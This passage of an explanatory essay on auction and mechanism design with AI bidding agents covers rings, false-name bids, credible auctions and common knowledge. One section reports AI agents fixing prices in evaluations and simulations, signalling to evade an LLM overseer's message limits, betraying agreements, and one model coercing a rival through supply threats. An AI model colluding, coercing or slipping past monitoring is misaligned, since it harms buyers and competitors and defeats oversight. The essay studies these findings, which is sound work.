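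The difference arises after a tie breaks. Suppose both algorithms bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. If one then tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. It could also win with 0.80, but would earn only 0.20, so it learns to stay just above its rival. The rival now earns nothing and tries other bids until it reaches 0.35 too. Both then earn 0.325, less than the 0.35 they each earned when both bid 0.30. Their tables still contain the higher estimate for 0.30, so they try that bid again and can drift back down.

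In a second-price auction, an algorithm that outbids a rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid towards its rival's. The rival may then have to bid much more to win again, so the next tie tends to be at a higher bid, and eventually both reach 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether strategy-proofness explains why bids stay competitive in second-price auctions, and rejected that explanation. They made the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids, with most of the weight on the lower one. Bids remained competitive even though honest bidding was no longer always best. Second-price bids also did not stay low when both algorithms started at a low bid. But when they programmed the algorithms to favour lower bids, bids fell in second-price auctions too, which supports their account.

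They call the low bids tacitly collusive, although algorithms with no memory can't threaten to punish a rival.

A seller can fix the problem without changing the format by revealing the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, the algorithms could update their estimates for every possible bid, not just the one they had made. After a rival moved to 0.35, their estimate for 0.30 fell because that bid would have lost, and they stopped returning to it. First-price bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that algorithms with memory might instead use the information to take turns winning.

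The result depends on the algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the table's starting values, which were unusually high in the original experiment to encourage exploration. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the format made almost no difference to revenue when bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used learning algorithms that account for their current circumstances, and first-price auctions earned more when they used software that paces spending to fit a budget. A seller who doesn't know what software the bidders use can't tell from these studies which format will earn more.

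### Honest reports of the wrong value

All these mechanisms assume that the participant knows what it wants. An AI agent bids its estimate of the principal's value, and strategy-proofness only ensures that the agent has no reason to distort that estimate. Suppose Ada's agent has misunderstood her and thinks the bike is worth $6 to her instead of $10. It honestly bids $6 and loses to Ben's $7, so Ada misses the $3 she would have gained by buying the bike for $7. If her agent thinks the bike is worth $13 and Ben's agent bids $11, Ada pays $11 for a bike that is worth $10 to her.

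Small misunderstandings cost little in a second-price auction, because they matter only if the rival's bid falls between the true value and the estimate. If Ben's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, an error of e dollars costs Ada e²/40 dollars on average. A $2 error costs her 10 cents and a $4 error costs 40 cents, compared with an average gain of $2.50 from a correct bid. Large errors can be costly, and no auction rule would have made the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal a good purchase.

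Even a true statement about the principal can lead the agent to bid badly. Zhu and colleagues told bidders in a second-price auction to be cautious about risk, for example by paying no more than $4 for an even chance of $0 or $10. The best bid in this auction is the item's full value to the bidder, whatever their attitude to risk. But the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and all four older models did worse. When told to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average. The researchers assigned these attitudes themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about real principals. Still, a cautious person who truthfully said so to such an agent would have missed purchases they wanted.

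Strategy-proof rules can remove a principal's reason to mislead its own agent. In bargaining, a principal may gain by giving its agent a false minimum or misstating its patience. In a second-price auction, a principal whose agent bids what it is told has no reason to state anything but its true value. However, the auctioneer can't tell whether a $6 bid comes from an agent whose principal values the bike at $6 or from Ada's agent, which bids honestly but has her value wrong. Only Ada can catch that mistake, and she needs to see the figure before her agent bids.

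## Coalitions, false identities and dishonest auctioneers

Strategy-proofness means that a participant can't gain by lying if she acts alone, uses a single name and faces an auctioneer who follows the rules. In a second-price auction, for example, Ada can't gain by misreporting her own value. She may still gain if Ben misreports with her or if she bids under several names, and the auctioneer may gain by misreporting Ben's bid to her.

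### Bidding rings

A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group of participants can misreport together so that at least one member is better off and none is worse off. The second-price auction fails this test. The bike is worth $10 to Ada and $7 to Ben, so with honest bids Ada wins and pays $7. If Ben bids $0 instead, Ada pays nothing, and Ben is no worse off because he would have lost anyway. A weaker definition rules out only joint lies that make every member of the group better off. The second-price auction meets this definition if bidders can't pay each other, because only the member who wins the bike can gain. If Ada can pay Ben $3 to bid $0, both gain, and the auction fails the weaker test.

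Bidders who agree not to compete with each other form a bidding ring. The second-price rule makes a ring easy to police. Ada still bids her full $10, which doesn't raise the price she pays because she pays only the second-highest bid. To win by breaking the agreement, Ben has to bid more than $10 for a bike worth $7 to him. In a first-price auction, Ada has to bid low to profit from the ring. If she bids $1, Ben can take the bike for $1.01, so the ring needs another way to punish him.

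No other pricing rule fixes this in an auction that is strategy-proof, always sells to the bidder with the highest value, and charges losers nothing. In such an auction, the price can't depend on the winner's own bid, so it must equal the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the second-highest bid. The second-price auction is therefore the only auction with these properties, and a ring whose members can pay each other defeats it.

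A seller can protect itself by offering the bike at a fixed price, which a ring can't push down. The ring can still choose which member buys, but the seller receives the same amount. However, a fixed price is less efficient than a second-price auction, because the bike sometimes stays unsold and sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. Suppose the values of two honest bidders are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, and the seller picks a buyer at random if both accept. The fixed price that yields the largest average surplus is $6.67. That surplus is $11.85, compared with $13.33 in a second-price auction.

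A reserve price, the minimum at which the seller will sell, limits how far a ring can lower the price but sometimes prevents a sale. With a reserve of $5, the ring lowers Ada's price from $7 to $5 instead of to zero. But even without a ring, the bike stays unsold one time in sixteen, when both bidders value it below $5.

### Price agreements between AI agents

LLM agents can negotiate a ring in ordinary text if they have a way to send messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* tested this with five sellers, whose cost was $80 per lot, and five buyers, who valued each lot at $100. All ran on GPT-4.1, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In ten sessions, the sellers could message each other once a round. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude.

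The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers call prices above $90 supracompetitive because $90 is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. By the usual definition, though, any price from $80 to $100 is a competitive equilibrium, since five buyers each want one unit and five sellers each have one to sell. Comparing prices with and without messages is therefore more informative than comparing them with $90.

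Messages did make the sellers' asking prices higher and more alike, and an LLM judge found more signs of coordination in their private reasoning. But the sellers' total profit was lower on average, at $451 with messages and $613 without, though this difference is also uncertain. Given the average prices, those profits correspond to roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers apparently agreed to ask for more than the buyers would pay.

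The researchers then added an LLM overseer that read the messages. If it found blatant collusion, the software limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers kept signalling with "~" or "↓", but the average price fell to $86.24. In another condition, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins. The price rose to about $96, with or without the overseer. The rise isn't clear evidence of collusion, because the message also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price on its own.

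Explicit agreements appear in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which AI agents run vending machines for a year. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes tests of the model, gives an example. Opus told one competitor that Opus and a second competitor were "aligning on $2.50 for standard items" and $3.00 for water, and asked the first to charge similar prices. The prompt included an instruction to do "what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic was unsure how much this instruction contributed, but warned developers to be careful with such wording.

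Newer models differ in how readily they make such agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) described five competitive runs in which the agents could email each other. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

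In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An instruction to obey the law might therefore not be enough, since the model had already described price-fixing as illegal. Despite the cartels, it finished behind both other models.

An agent may propose a minimum price and then undercut it. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on a later run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, which reduced its margin by one cent a bottle and made its machine the cheapest.

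The simulation may encourage such betrayals. A prompt that Anthropic published from the competitive version tells agents to maximise their profits relative to their competitors', and says that only the most profitable will continue operating. An agreement that helps everyone equally does nothing for an agent with that goal, while breaking one raises its own profit and lowers the others'. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had this prompt, used coercion rather than an agreement. It became a competitor's wholesale supplier, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices.

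A price agreement that nobody enforces isn't collusion by the definition used so far, but it could still break competition law. Unlike the agents in the earlier pricing experiments, these agents left written offers and acceptances that a prosecutor could read.

### Copies that move together

Monitoring messages does not help if agents can coordinate without them. Copies of one model with similar prompts tend to make similar choices, and a strategy-proof mechanism may still be vulnerable when many participants lie at once.

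Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents are copies that both bid half their principal's value in a second-price auction. They bid $5 and $3.50, so Ada still wins, but she pays $3.50 instead of $7. Neither agent knows the other's value or pays the other. If Ben's agent alone switched to an honest bid of $7, it would win the bike for $5 and gain $2, so the low price lasts only while Ben's agent underbids along with Ada's. The agents don't have to intend to collude. GPT-4o bid about 88% of its value in the second-price auctions described earlier, and if every bidder does that, the seller loses about 12% of the price.

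A more sophisticated agent might reason about its copies. In the one-round game between two bike sellers, an agent that expects its copy to choose the same price would ask $65, since both sellers earn more at $65 than at $55. The standard reply is that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each would still earn more by undercutting. Decision theorists disagree about which argument is right, and an LLM might follow either.

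So far, there is little evidence that copies of the same model coordinate better than different models do. In the double auction study, the average price was $91.44 when all five sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all five ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three ran on GPT-4.1 and two on Claude. The mixed group earned the highest total profit, but all these differences could be due to chance.

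If copies do start to bid low together, a regulator won't find an agreement to prosecute. A reserve price would still limit the damage, since it works whatever the reason for the low bids.

### One bidder under several names

A ring needs at least two bidders, but on the internet one bidder can pretend to be several. In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) define false-name bids as bids that a single bidder submits under multiple identifiers, such as several email addresses.

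Suppose a seller auctions two concert tickets using VCG, which charges each winner the loss it causes the other bidders. Dora wants both tickets or neither and values the pair at $10. Emil also wants only the pair and values it at $8. If both bid honestly, Dora wins and pays $8.

Now suppose Emil enters under two names and bids $9 for one ticket under each. The bids total $18, more than Dora's $10, so Emil wins both tickets. Without the first name, the other bidders' total value would be $10, because Dora would win the pair. With it, their total is $9, Emil's bid under the second name. Emil therefore pays the $1 difference under the first name, and the same calculation gives $1 under the second. He pays $2 for tickets worth $8 to him and gains $6. The seller's revenue falls from $8 to $2, and the tickets go to the person who values them less.

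The trick is risky if Emil doesn't know Dora's value. If it were $15, each name would pay $6, and Emil would pay $12 for tickets worth $8. The trick also relies on Dora wanting both tickets or neither. If she valued a single ticket at $5, each of Emil's names would pay $5, and he would lose $2.

A mechanism is false-name-proof if a bidder always does best by reporting honestly under one name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that VCG is not false-name-proof, and that no false-name-proof auction for several goods can always achieve an efficient outcome. In *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions*, Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues (2009) identified a condition, subadditivity, that distinguishes the allocation rules that can be made false-name-proof. Roughly, buying several goods under one name must never cost more than buying them separately under several. VCG violated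 this condition with Emil, who would have paid $10 for the pair under one name but paid only $2 under two.

The simplest false-name-proof method is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. Extra names are then useless, because a second bid from the same person can only raise the price that person pays. But bundling can greatly reduce the surplus. In the earlier example, Ada would pay up to $10 for the bike alone, Ben $7 for the trailer alone, and Chloe $12 for both. If the goods are sold as a bundle, Chloe wins them and the surplus is $12, instead of the $17 from giving Ada the bike and Ben the trailer.

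*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same three researchers, proposes a less drastic method called LDS. The auctioneer sets reserve prices, considers large bundles first, and divides them only if the bids are too low. LDS withstands false names and produced a larger surplus in simulations than always selling a single bundle, but it doesn't guarantee the best allocation.

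### Verifying who is behind an agent

The alternative is to keep the efficient mechanism and stop people from using several names. Yokoo, in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, considered this hopeless, because identifying every participant on the internet was "virtually impossible". AI agents make false names easier to use, because a principal can now run ten convincing bidders by copying a prompt ten times.

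A market could require each agent to prove which person or company it acts for, and allow each principal only one bidder. Verifying the agent isn't enough, because ten genuine copies of a reputable model may all work for the same person. Someone therefore has to check the principals' documents or bank accounts and protect the records, and people without the right documents lose access.

Even perfect identity checks would not stop Emil from asking his sister to enter the second bid. The false-name problem would then become a bidding ring of two, which at least requires an accomplice. Companies can also set up subsidiaries, so the rules would have to treat firms with a common owner as one bidder.

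A fee for each name is simpler and more private. Emil gains $6 from two names, so a fee of more than $3 per name would stop him. The fee would also keep out honest bidders who expect to gain less than it. For occasional sales of cheap goods, selling everything as one bundle or at a fixed price may work better. Verification makes more sense where the same firms trade valuable goods repeatedly, so that the cost of a check is spread over many auctions.

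### When the auctioneer lies

Even with verified bidders and no ring, Ada has to trust the auctioneer. Suppose she bids $10 and Ben bids $7 in a sealed second-price auction. Ada should pay $7, but the auctioneer can say the second bid was $9.90 and keep the extra $2.90. Ada can't detect the lie, because a bid of $9.90 was possible, and Ben has lost either way. If Ada expects this, she should bid less than her value, so the auction is no longer strategy-proof in practice.

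*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder detects it. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer still does best by following the rules. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what she bid and would notice if she were charged any other price.

An ascending auction can also be credible. After Ben drops out, the auctioneer could pretend that he is still bidding and keep raising the price, but Ada might then drop out too, leaving the item unsold. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, so a reserve price of $10 maximises the seller's average revenue. If Ben quits at $12, the auctioneer can sell to Ada for $12. If the auctioneer keeps up the pretence until $14, Ada is still there with probability 6/8, so the average revenue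 is only $10.50. Without a reserve price, the lie could raise revenue. For example, if Ben quits at $7, pretending until $10 yields an average of about $7.70, compared with $7 from selling honestly.

Akbarpour and Li's trilemma is that no revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once. In a static auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The result assumes that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Each of the three standard formats has two of the properties.

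| Format, with the best reserve price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Under these assumptions, the first-price auction is the only credible static format, and the ascending auction is the only credible strategy-proof one.

Which property to give up depends on the market. A passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019) points out that some internet advertising auctions must finish in milliseconds, which rules out several rounds of bidding. Elsewhere, extra rounds are little burden when AI agents do the bidding. The ascending format also reduced the bidding errors of older LLMs. But it has the same weakness to rings as the second-price auction, because Ada can stay in until $10 and Ben gains nothing by competing with her. A seller more worried about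 a ring than about bidding errors might prefer a first-price auction.

Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible if only the seller knows its own cost. In their example, where bidders' values go up to $20, a seller with no cost should refuse bids below $10, and a seller with a cost of $4 should refuse bids below $12. But if the seller with the $4 cost receives a $10 bid, it gains $6 by accepting it and acting as if it had no cost. Banchio and colleagues find that an ascending auction can solve this problem, while a descending one may not.

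### Sealed bids that anyone can check

Cryptography makes it possible to keep bids sealed in a second-price auction and still catch the auctioneer's lie. Each bidder computes a code from its bid and a secret random number, and posts the code on a public board. Nobody can work out the bid from the code, and the bidder can't later find a different bid that fits it. Once all the codes are posted, the bidders reveal their bids and random numbers, and everyone can check them against the codes, so the auctioneer can no longer report Ben's $7 bid as $9.90.

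But the auctioneer can still invent bidders. He could post codes for bids of $8, $9.90 and $11 under false names, wait until Ada reveals her $10, and then reveal only the first two. The $11 bidder seems to have lost interest, and Ada pays $9.90.

A deposit can prevent this. If every bidder must put down $3 and forfeits it for not revealing a bid, the auctioneer loses $3 by leaving the $11 bid unopened, which is more than the $2.90 he gains. The forfeited money must go to someone else, or he would be paying himself. If he invents only one bid, he has to choose it before seeing Ada's, so it acts as a secret reserve price. This gains him nothing on average if the public reserve is already the best one.

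This is a good reply to the trilemma, though it works by changing the assumptions. The auction has two rounds and a public board, while Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer talks to bidders privately. Honest bidders must also put down deposits, which may be large for expensive goods and which they lose if their connection fails. Losing bids become public unless the market adds further cryptography. Verified identities would reduce the need for deposits, provided that someone other than the auctioneer verifies them.

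Widespread use of the same AI agents could also make an auctioneer's lies easier to detect. In Akbarpour and Li's model, an auctioneer can lie safely as long as no single bidder notices. But if one company's agents bid for both Ada and Ben, its logs contain both bids, and the company could see that a claimed second bid of $9.90 didn't match Ben's, the only other bid. The company could also use those logs to run a bidding ring.

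## Common knowledge, and mechanisms that need less of it

In a first-price auction, Ada's agent is right to bid half her value only if Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20 and his agent also bids half. His agent will do that only if it believes the same about Ada's value and expects her agent to bid half, and so on. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, points out that Nash equilibrium presumes common knowledge of the game, including all the players and their possible moves. He doubts that this is reasonable for large internet auctions.

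### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. Common knowledge also requires everyone to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. Each student may think that only she knows, so the fact is only mutual knowledge. If one student says aloud to the class that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

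Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in 1976. His definition starts from a list of possible states of the world and groups together the states that a participant can't tell apart. The participant knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the true state. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents look up the age of a used bike in different databases, and the precision of each database is common knowledge.

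| Age of the bike in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent learns** | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| **Ben's agent learns** | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the bike is one year old, both agents know that it is less than four years old. Ada's agent also knows that Ben's agent knows this, because Ben's database gives the same answer for one year and for two. But Ben's agent can't rule out that the bike is three years old, and in that case Ada's agent would think it might be four. So Ben's agent doesn't know that Ada's agent knows the bike is less than four years old, and this fact is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge.

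Aumann proved that a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that can be reached from the true one by a series of steps. Each step goes from one state to another that one of the agents can't distinguish from it. Here the bike is one year old. Ben can't distinguish one year from three using his database, and Ada can't distinguish three from four using hers. No series of steps reaches five, so it is common knowledge that the bike is less than five years old.

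### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a very long chain of "I know that you know" can lead to very different results from common knowledge. The version below uses the payoffs from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014), but with two agents planning an order instead of two generals planning an attack.

A wholesaler offers a bulk discount half the time. If there is a discount and both Ada's and Ben's agents order, each gains $1. An agent that orders alone, or when there is no discount, loses $2. At first, only Ada's agent knows whether there is a discount. If there is, its computer automatically sends a message to Ben's agent's computer, and the two computers then take turns confirming each message they receive. Each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each agent sees only how many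 messages its own computer sent.

On average, 19 messages arrive before one goes missing. Even so, neither agent should ever order:

1. If there is no discount, Ada's agent doesn't order.
2. If Ben's agent receives nothing, there is probably no discount. The probability is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so it doesn't order either.
3. Suppose Ada's agent has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing, which has probability 0.05, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The probability that its own message went missing is therefore 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51, and in that case Ben's agent won't order. Even if Ben's agent would order in the other case, ordering would earn Ada's agent 0.49 × $1 − 0.51 × $2 = −$0.54 on average.
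4. If Ben's agent has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, the probability that its confirmation went missing is again 0.51. Ada's agent is then in the position described in step 3 and won't order, so Ben's agent won't either.

The same calculation applies after every further message. A more reliable network doesn't help, because an agent that gets no reply always thinks its own message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. But the argument depends on the payoffs. If ordering alone cost only $0.50, Ada's agent could gain by ordering after its first message, since 0.49 × $1 − 0.51 × $0.50 is about $0.23.

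*Knowledge and Common Knowledge* proves that participants can't attain common knowledge when communication isn't guaranteed. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that players can coordinate if a mediator informs them both, even though the game is at most mutual knowledge. Suppose a platform sends each agent one message about the discount, and each message has an independent 0.05 probability of going missing. An agent that receives its message knows that the other has probably received one too, so ordering earns it 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $2 = $0.85 on average. The agents can therefore coordinate after two messages sent in parallel, which they couldn't do by exchanging any number of confirmations.

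### Why people coordinate anyway

People often do coordinate in laboratory versions of this game. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites several such studies and argues that coordinating is sensible. To illustrate, he imagines a general explaining to his queen that the army was not ready to attack after only seventeen messages.

Experience may weaken this objection. Strzalecki describes an experiment reported by Colin Camerer in which people at first coordinated after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate. Rubinstein's analysis may therefore describe experienced players better than beginners, though Strzalecki notes that people behaved differently in some similar games.

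Strzalecki's own explanation is that people reason only a limited number of steps and expect the same of others. With these payoffs, ordering is worthwhile if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to order. Suppose all agents that reason only a few steps order once they have sent five messages. A more sophisticated agent that thinks more than two-thirds of its possible partners are like this will order once it has sent six, however many steps it can reason. Strzalecki proves a general version, in which some finite number of messages is enough for every agent to order.

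Lederman instead rejects the assumption that the players' rationality is common belief. He calls a general rational if he attacks only when he believes the other will. If rationality in this sense is common belief, the generals can't attack without common belief that they will. But if they believe in each other's rationality only to some finite depth, however great, rational generals can attack after finitely many messages. Lederman considers common knowledge of rationality a technical assumption that makes models easier to solve. He shows that coordination can be rational, but not how many messages it takes.

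Doubts about other players can also destroy coordination. In an example of Halpern's, a group of agents is bargaining, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by leaving. But suppose a reliable agent is bargaining with 99 others, each of which independently has a 1% chance of leaving because of a fault. The probability that all 99 stay is 37%, so staying is worth 0.74 on average, and the reliable agent should leave and get 1.

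Strzalecki's and Lederman's explanations would not apply to two AI agents that both follow the whole argument and commonly expect each other to do so, so better reasoning could make coordination in the electronic mail game harder. The LLM experiments described so far don't settle this, because they mostly varied what agents knew about the game, such as a rival's past prices, rather than what they knew about each other's knowledge. A direct test would give both agents the same facts and vary only whether each is told that the other has them.

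### When informed traders agree, and when they trade

Common knowledge also limits how far participants can disagree. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled all bikes that are one or four years old, and both agents initially consider the five ages equally likely. If the bike is one year old, Ada's agent thinks it is one or two, so it puts the probability of a recall at 1/2. Ben's agent thinks the bike is one, two or three, so it puts the probability at 1/3. Each agent can work out the other's figure from the table, but they still disagree.

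This is possible because the figures are not common knowledge. Ben's agent thinks the bike might be three years old. If it were, Ada's agent wouldn't know whether it was three, which would give Ben's agent a figure of 1/3, or four, which would give it a figure of 1. Now suppose Ben's agent announces its figure of 1/3, which rules out four years. Ada's agent then announces that its own figure is still 1/2. If the bike were three years old, Ada's agent would now know that and would have announced 0 instead. So Ben's agent can rule out three years as well, and its figure rises to 1/2.

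Aumann's agreement theorem shows that they must end up agreeing under three conditions:

- They have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They update these probabilities correctly, and it is common knowledge what each could have learned in each state.
- Their resulting probabilities for the event are common knowledge.

If Ada's figure is common knowledge, it must be the same in every state reachable from the true one, so it equals the average probability of the event over all those states. The same is true of Ben's. With a common prior, the two averages are the same, so Ada's and Ben's figures are equal.

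Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade in 1982. Suppose a share is worth either $10 or $20, and Ada's agent offers to sell it for $15. If her agent had good news about the share, it would keep it, so Ben's agent should treat the offer as bad news. Their no-trade theorem assumes the following:

- The traders have a common prior about the share's value.
- Before they received any private information, they had already made every trade that would benefit them all. Nobody still needs cash or insurance, for example.
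- Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
- It is common knowledge that the traders are rational and that they all accept the proposed trade.

Under these assumptions, new private information can't lead to a trade that anyone expects to gain from. If it is common knowledge that both agents accept a price of $15, the share must be worth at least $15 on average for Ben's agent to buy and at most $15 on average for Ada's to sell. Both averages cover the same states with the same probabilities, so the share is worth exactly $15 on average and neither side expects to gain.

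Differently informed traders therefore need some other reason to trade. In the sale of Celine's bike, the reason is that Rowan values it more than she does. On a stock exchange, some people sell because they need the money, and better-informed traders can profit from dealing with them. Traders may also have different priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main argument for a common prior, that people's probabilities should differ only if their information does. It also describes the reply that this merely restates the assumption.

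A trader may also make mistakes, or think that others are making them. In the share market that Henning and colleagues ran, all the LLM agents had the same information and started with the same holdings. Each share was worth 14, so at any other price one side was getting a bad deal. The trades at other prices are hard to explain if all the agents understood this and it was common knowledge that they did.

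### Agents that read each other's code

In all these examples, an agent has to infer what the other will do, which is unnecessary if the agents can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 result about such agents uses program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action, and in equilibrium no player can gain by submitting a different program.

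Suppose the two bike sellers each submit this program: "If the rival's program is identical to this one, ask $65. Otherwise ask $55." Both ask $65 and earn $12.50 on average. A seller that submits any other program faces a rival asking $55, so it can earn at most $7.50. The high price is therefore an equilibrium even though the sellers meet only once.

This program is fragile because a single extra space in the rival's code triggers the low price. A more flexible program asks $65 outright 5% of the time, and otherwise runs the rival's program and copies whatever it asks. Two such programs always ask $65, because sooner or later one of the nested simulations asks $65 outright. A rival that always asks $55 earns about $7.88 against this program, still less than $12.50.

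LLM agents get much less than this from running on the same model. An agent may not know which model its rival uses, and the rival's prompt matters too. In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, two prompts led the same model to charge quite different prices. Even an agent that knows both the model and the prompt can't necessarily read the parameters it shares with its rival. It can only ask itself what it would do in the rival's place, and the answer may vary because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random.

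In a program equilibrium, a seller that switches to an undercutting program causes its rival to ask $55. An agent that merely expects its copy to behave similarly faces no such threat, because the copy can't see whether the agent undercuts.

Exchanging prompts would come closer, for example if both prompts contained an instruction to ask $65 only if the rival's prompt includes the same instruction. But each seller would need proof that the rival uses the prompt it has shown, and the agents would have to follow the instruction reliably. UK AISI suggests that AI agents might share some of their code or written reasoning to make their commitments credible. It raises the open questions of how much agents need to see of each other to cooperate, and how much they can see before they collude.

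### Taking the whole surplus

A designer who knows what participants believe can exploit those beliefs. In the 1980s Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller can often take the entire surplus if bidders' values are correlated, so that each bidder can infer something about the others' values from their own.

Suppose Ada and Ben each value a bike at $10 or $20. With probability 0.8 they have the same value, and high and low values are equally likely. The seller runs a second-price auction, in which honest bidding is best. A bidder with a value of $10 gains nothing. A bidder with a value of $20 gains $10 if the other's value is $10, which happens 20% of the time, so the average gain is $2.

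The seller now adds a fee that depends only on the *other* bidder's bid. If the other bids $10, the bidder receives $0.67. If the other bids $20, the bidder pays $2.67. Honest bidding is still best, because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the fee. The average fee is

0.8 × (−$0.67) + 0.2 × $2.67 = $0

for a bidder with a value of $10, and

0.2 × (−$0.67) + 0.8 × $2.67 = $2

for a bidder with a value of $20. Each fee exactly cancels the bidder's average gain. The seller's average revenue rises from $14 to $16, which is the whole surplus, although the seller never knew either bidder's value in advance.

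The scheme depends on getting the bidders' beliefs exactly right. Suppose a bidder with a value of $20 thinks the other bidder has the same value with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. It expects to gain $1 in the auction and pay a fee of $2.33, so it doesn't take part. Two AI agents with the same value could easily have different beliefs, because they may run on different models or have seen different data, and no single set of fees would suit both.

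Weaker correlation also makes the fees very large. If the two values match with probability 0.51, the seller of a bike worth at most $20 has to pay a bidder $120 when the other bids $10, and charge $125 when the other bids $20. Few bidders would take that gamble. Ada and Ben could also both bid $10 and collect $120 each from the seller.

### Rules that work whatever the participants believe

Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory relies on too much common knowledge. A market can publish its rules, so it is reasonable to treat them as common knowledge. It is less reasonable to treat the probabilities that one participant assigns to another's value that way. Wilson wanted economists to keep reducing the common knowledge their analyses require, a demand now called the Wilson doctrine.

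Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked in 2005 which mechanisms work whatever participants believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. Their answer uses ex post incentive compatibility. A mechanism has this property if honest reporting is each participant's best choice when the others report honestly, whatever private information the others have.

This is the same as strategy-proofness when each participant knows its own value, but it is weaker when one participant's information matters to another. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents each inspect a used bike and score it in dollars. To each principal, the bike is worth their own agent's score plus half of the other's. The agent that reports the higher score wins, and its principal pays one and a half times the other agent's reported score. If Ada's agent scores the bike at 10 and Ben's at 6, and both report honestly, the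 bike is worth $13 to Ada and she pays $9. If Ben's agent had lied to win, Ben would have paid $15 for a bike worth $11 to him. Neither agent can gain by lying if the other is honest. But if Ben's agent reports 9 instead of 6, Ada pays $13.50 for a bike worth $13, so her agent would have done better to report a low score and lose.

Bergemann and Morris proved that if a designer wants one specific outcome for each combination of private information, a mechanism can achieve this under all beliefs only if honest reporting is ex post incentive compatible. Those beliefs include certainty, so honesty has to be best for an agent that is sure Ben's score is 6, for one that is sure it is 7, and so on for every possible score. The result can fail when several outcomes are acceptable or payments must balance, because the mechanism can then adapt to what participants believe.

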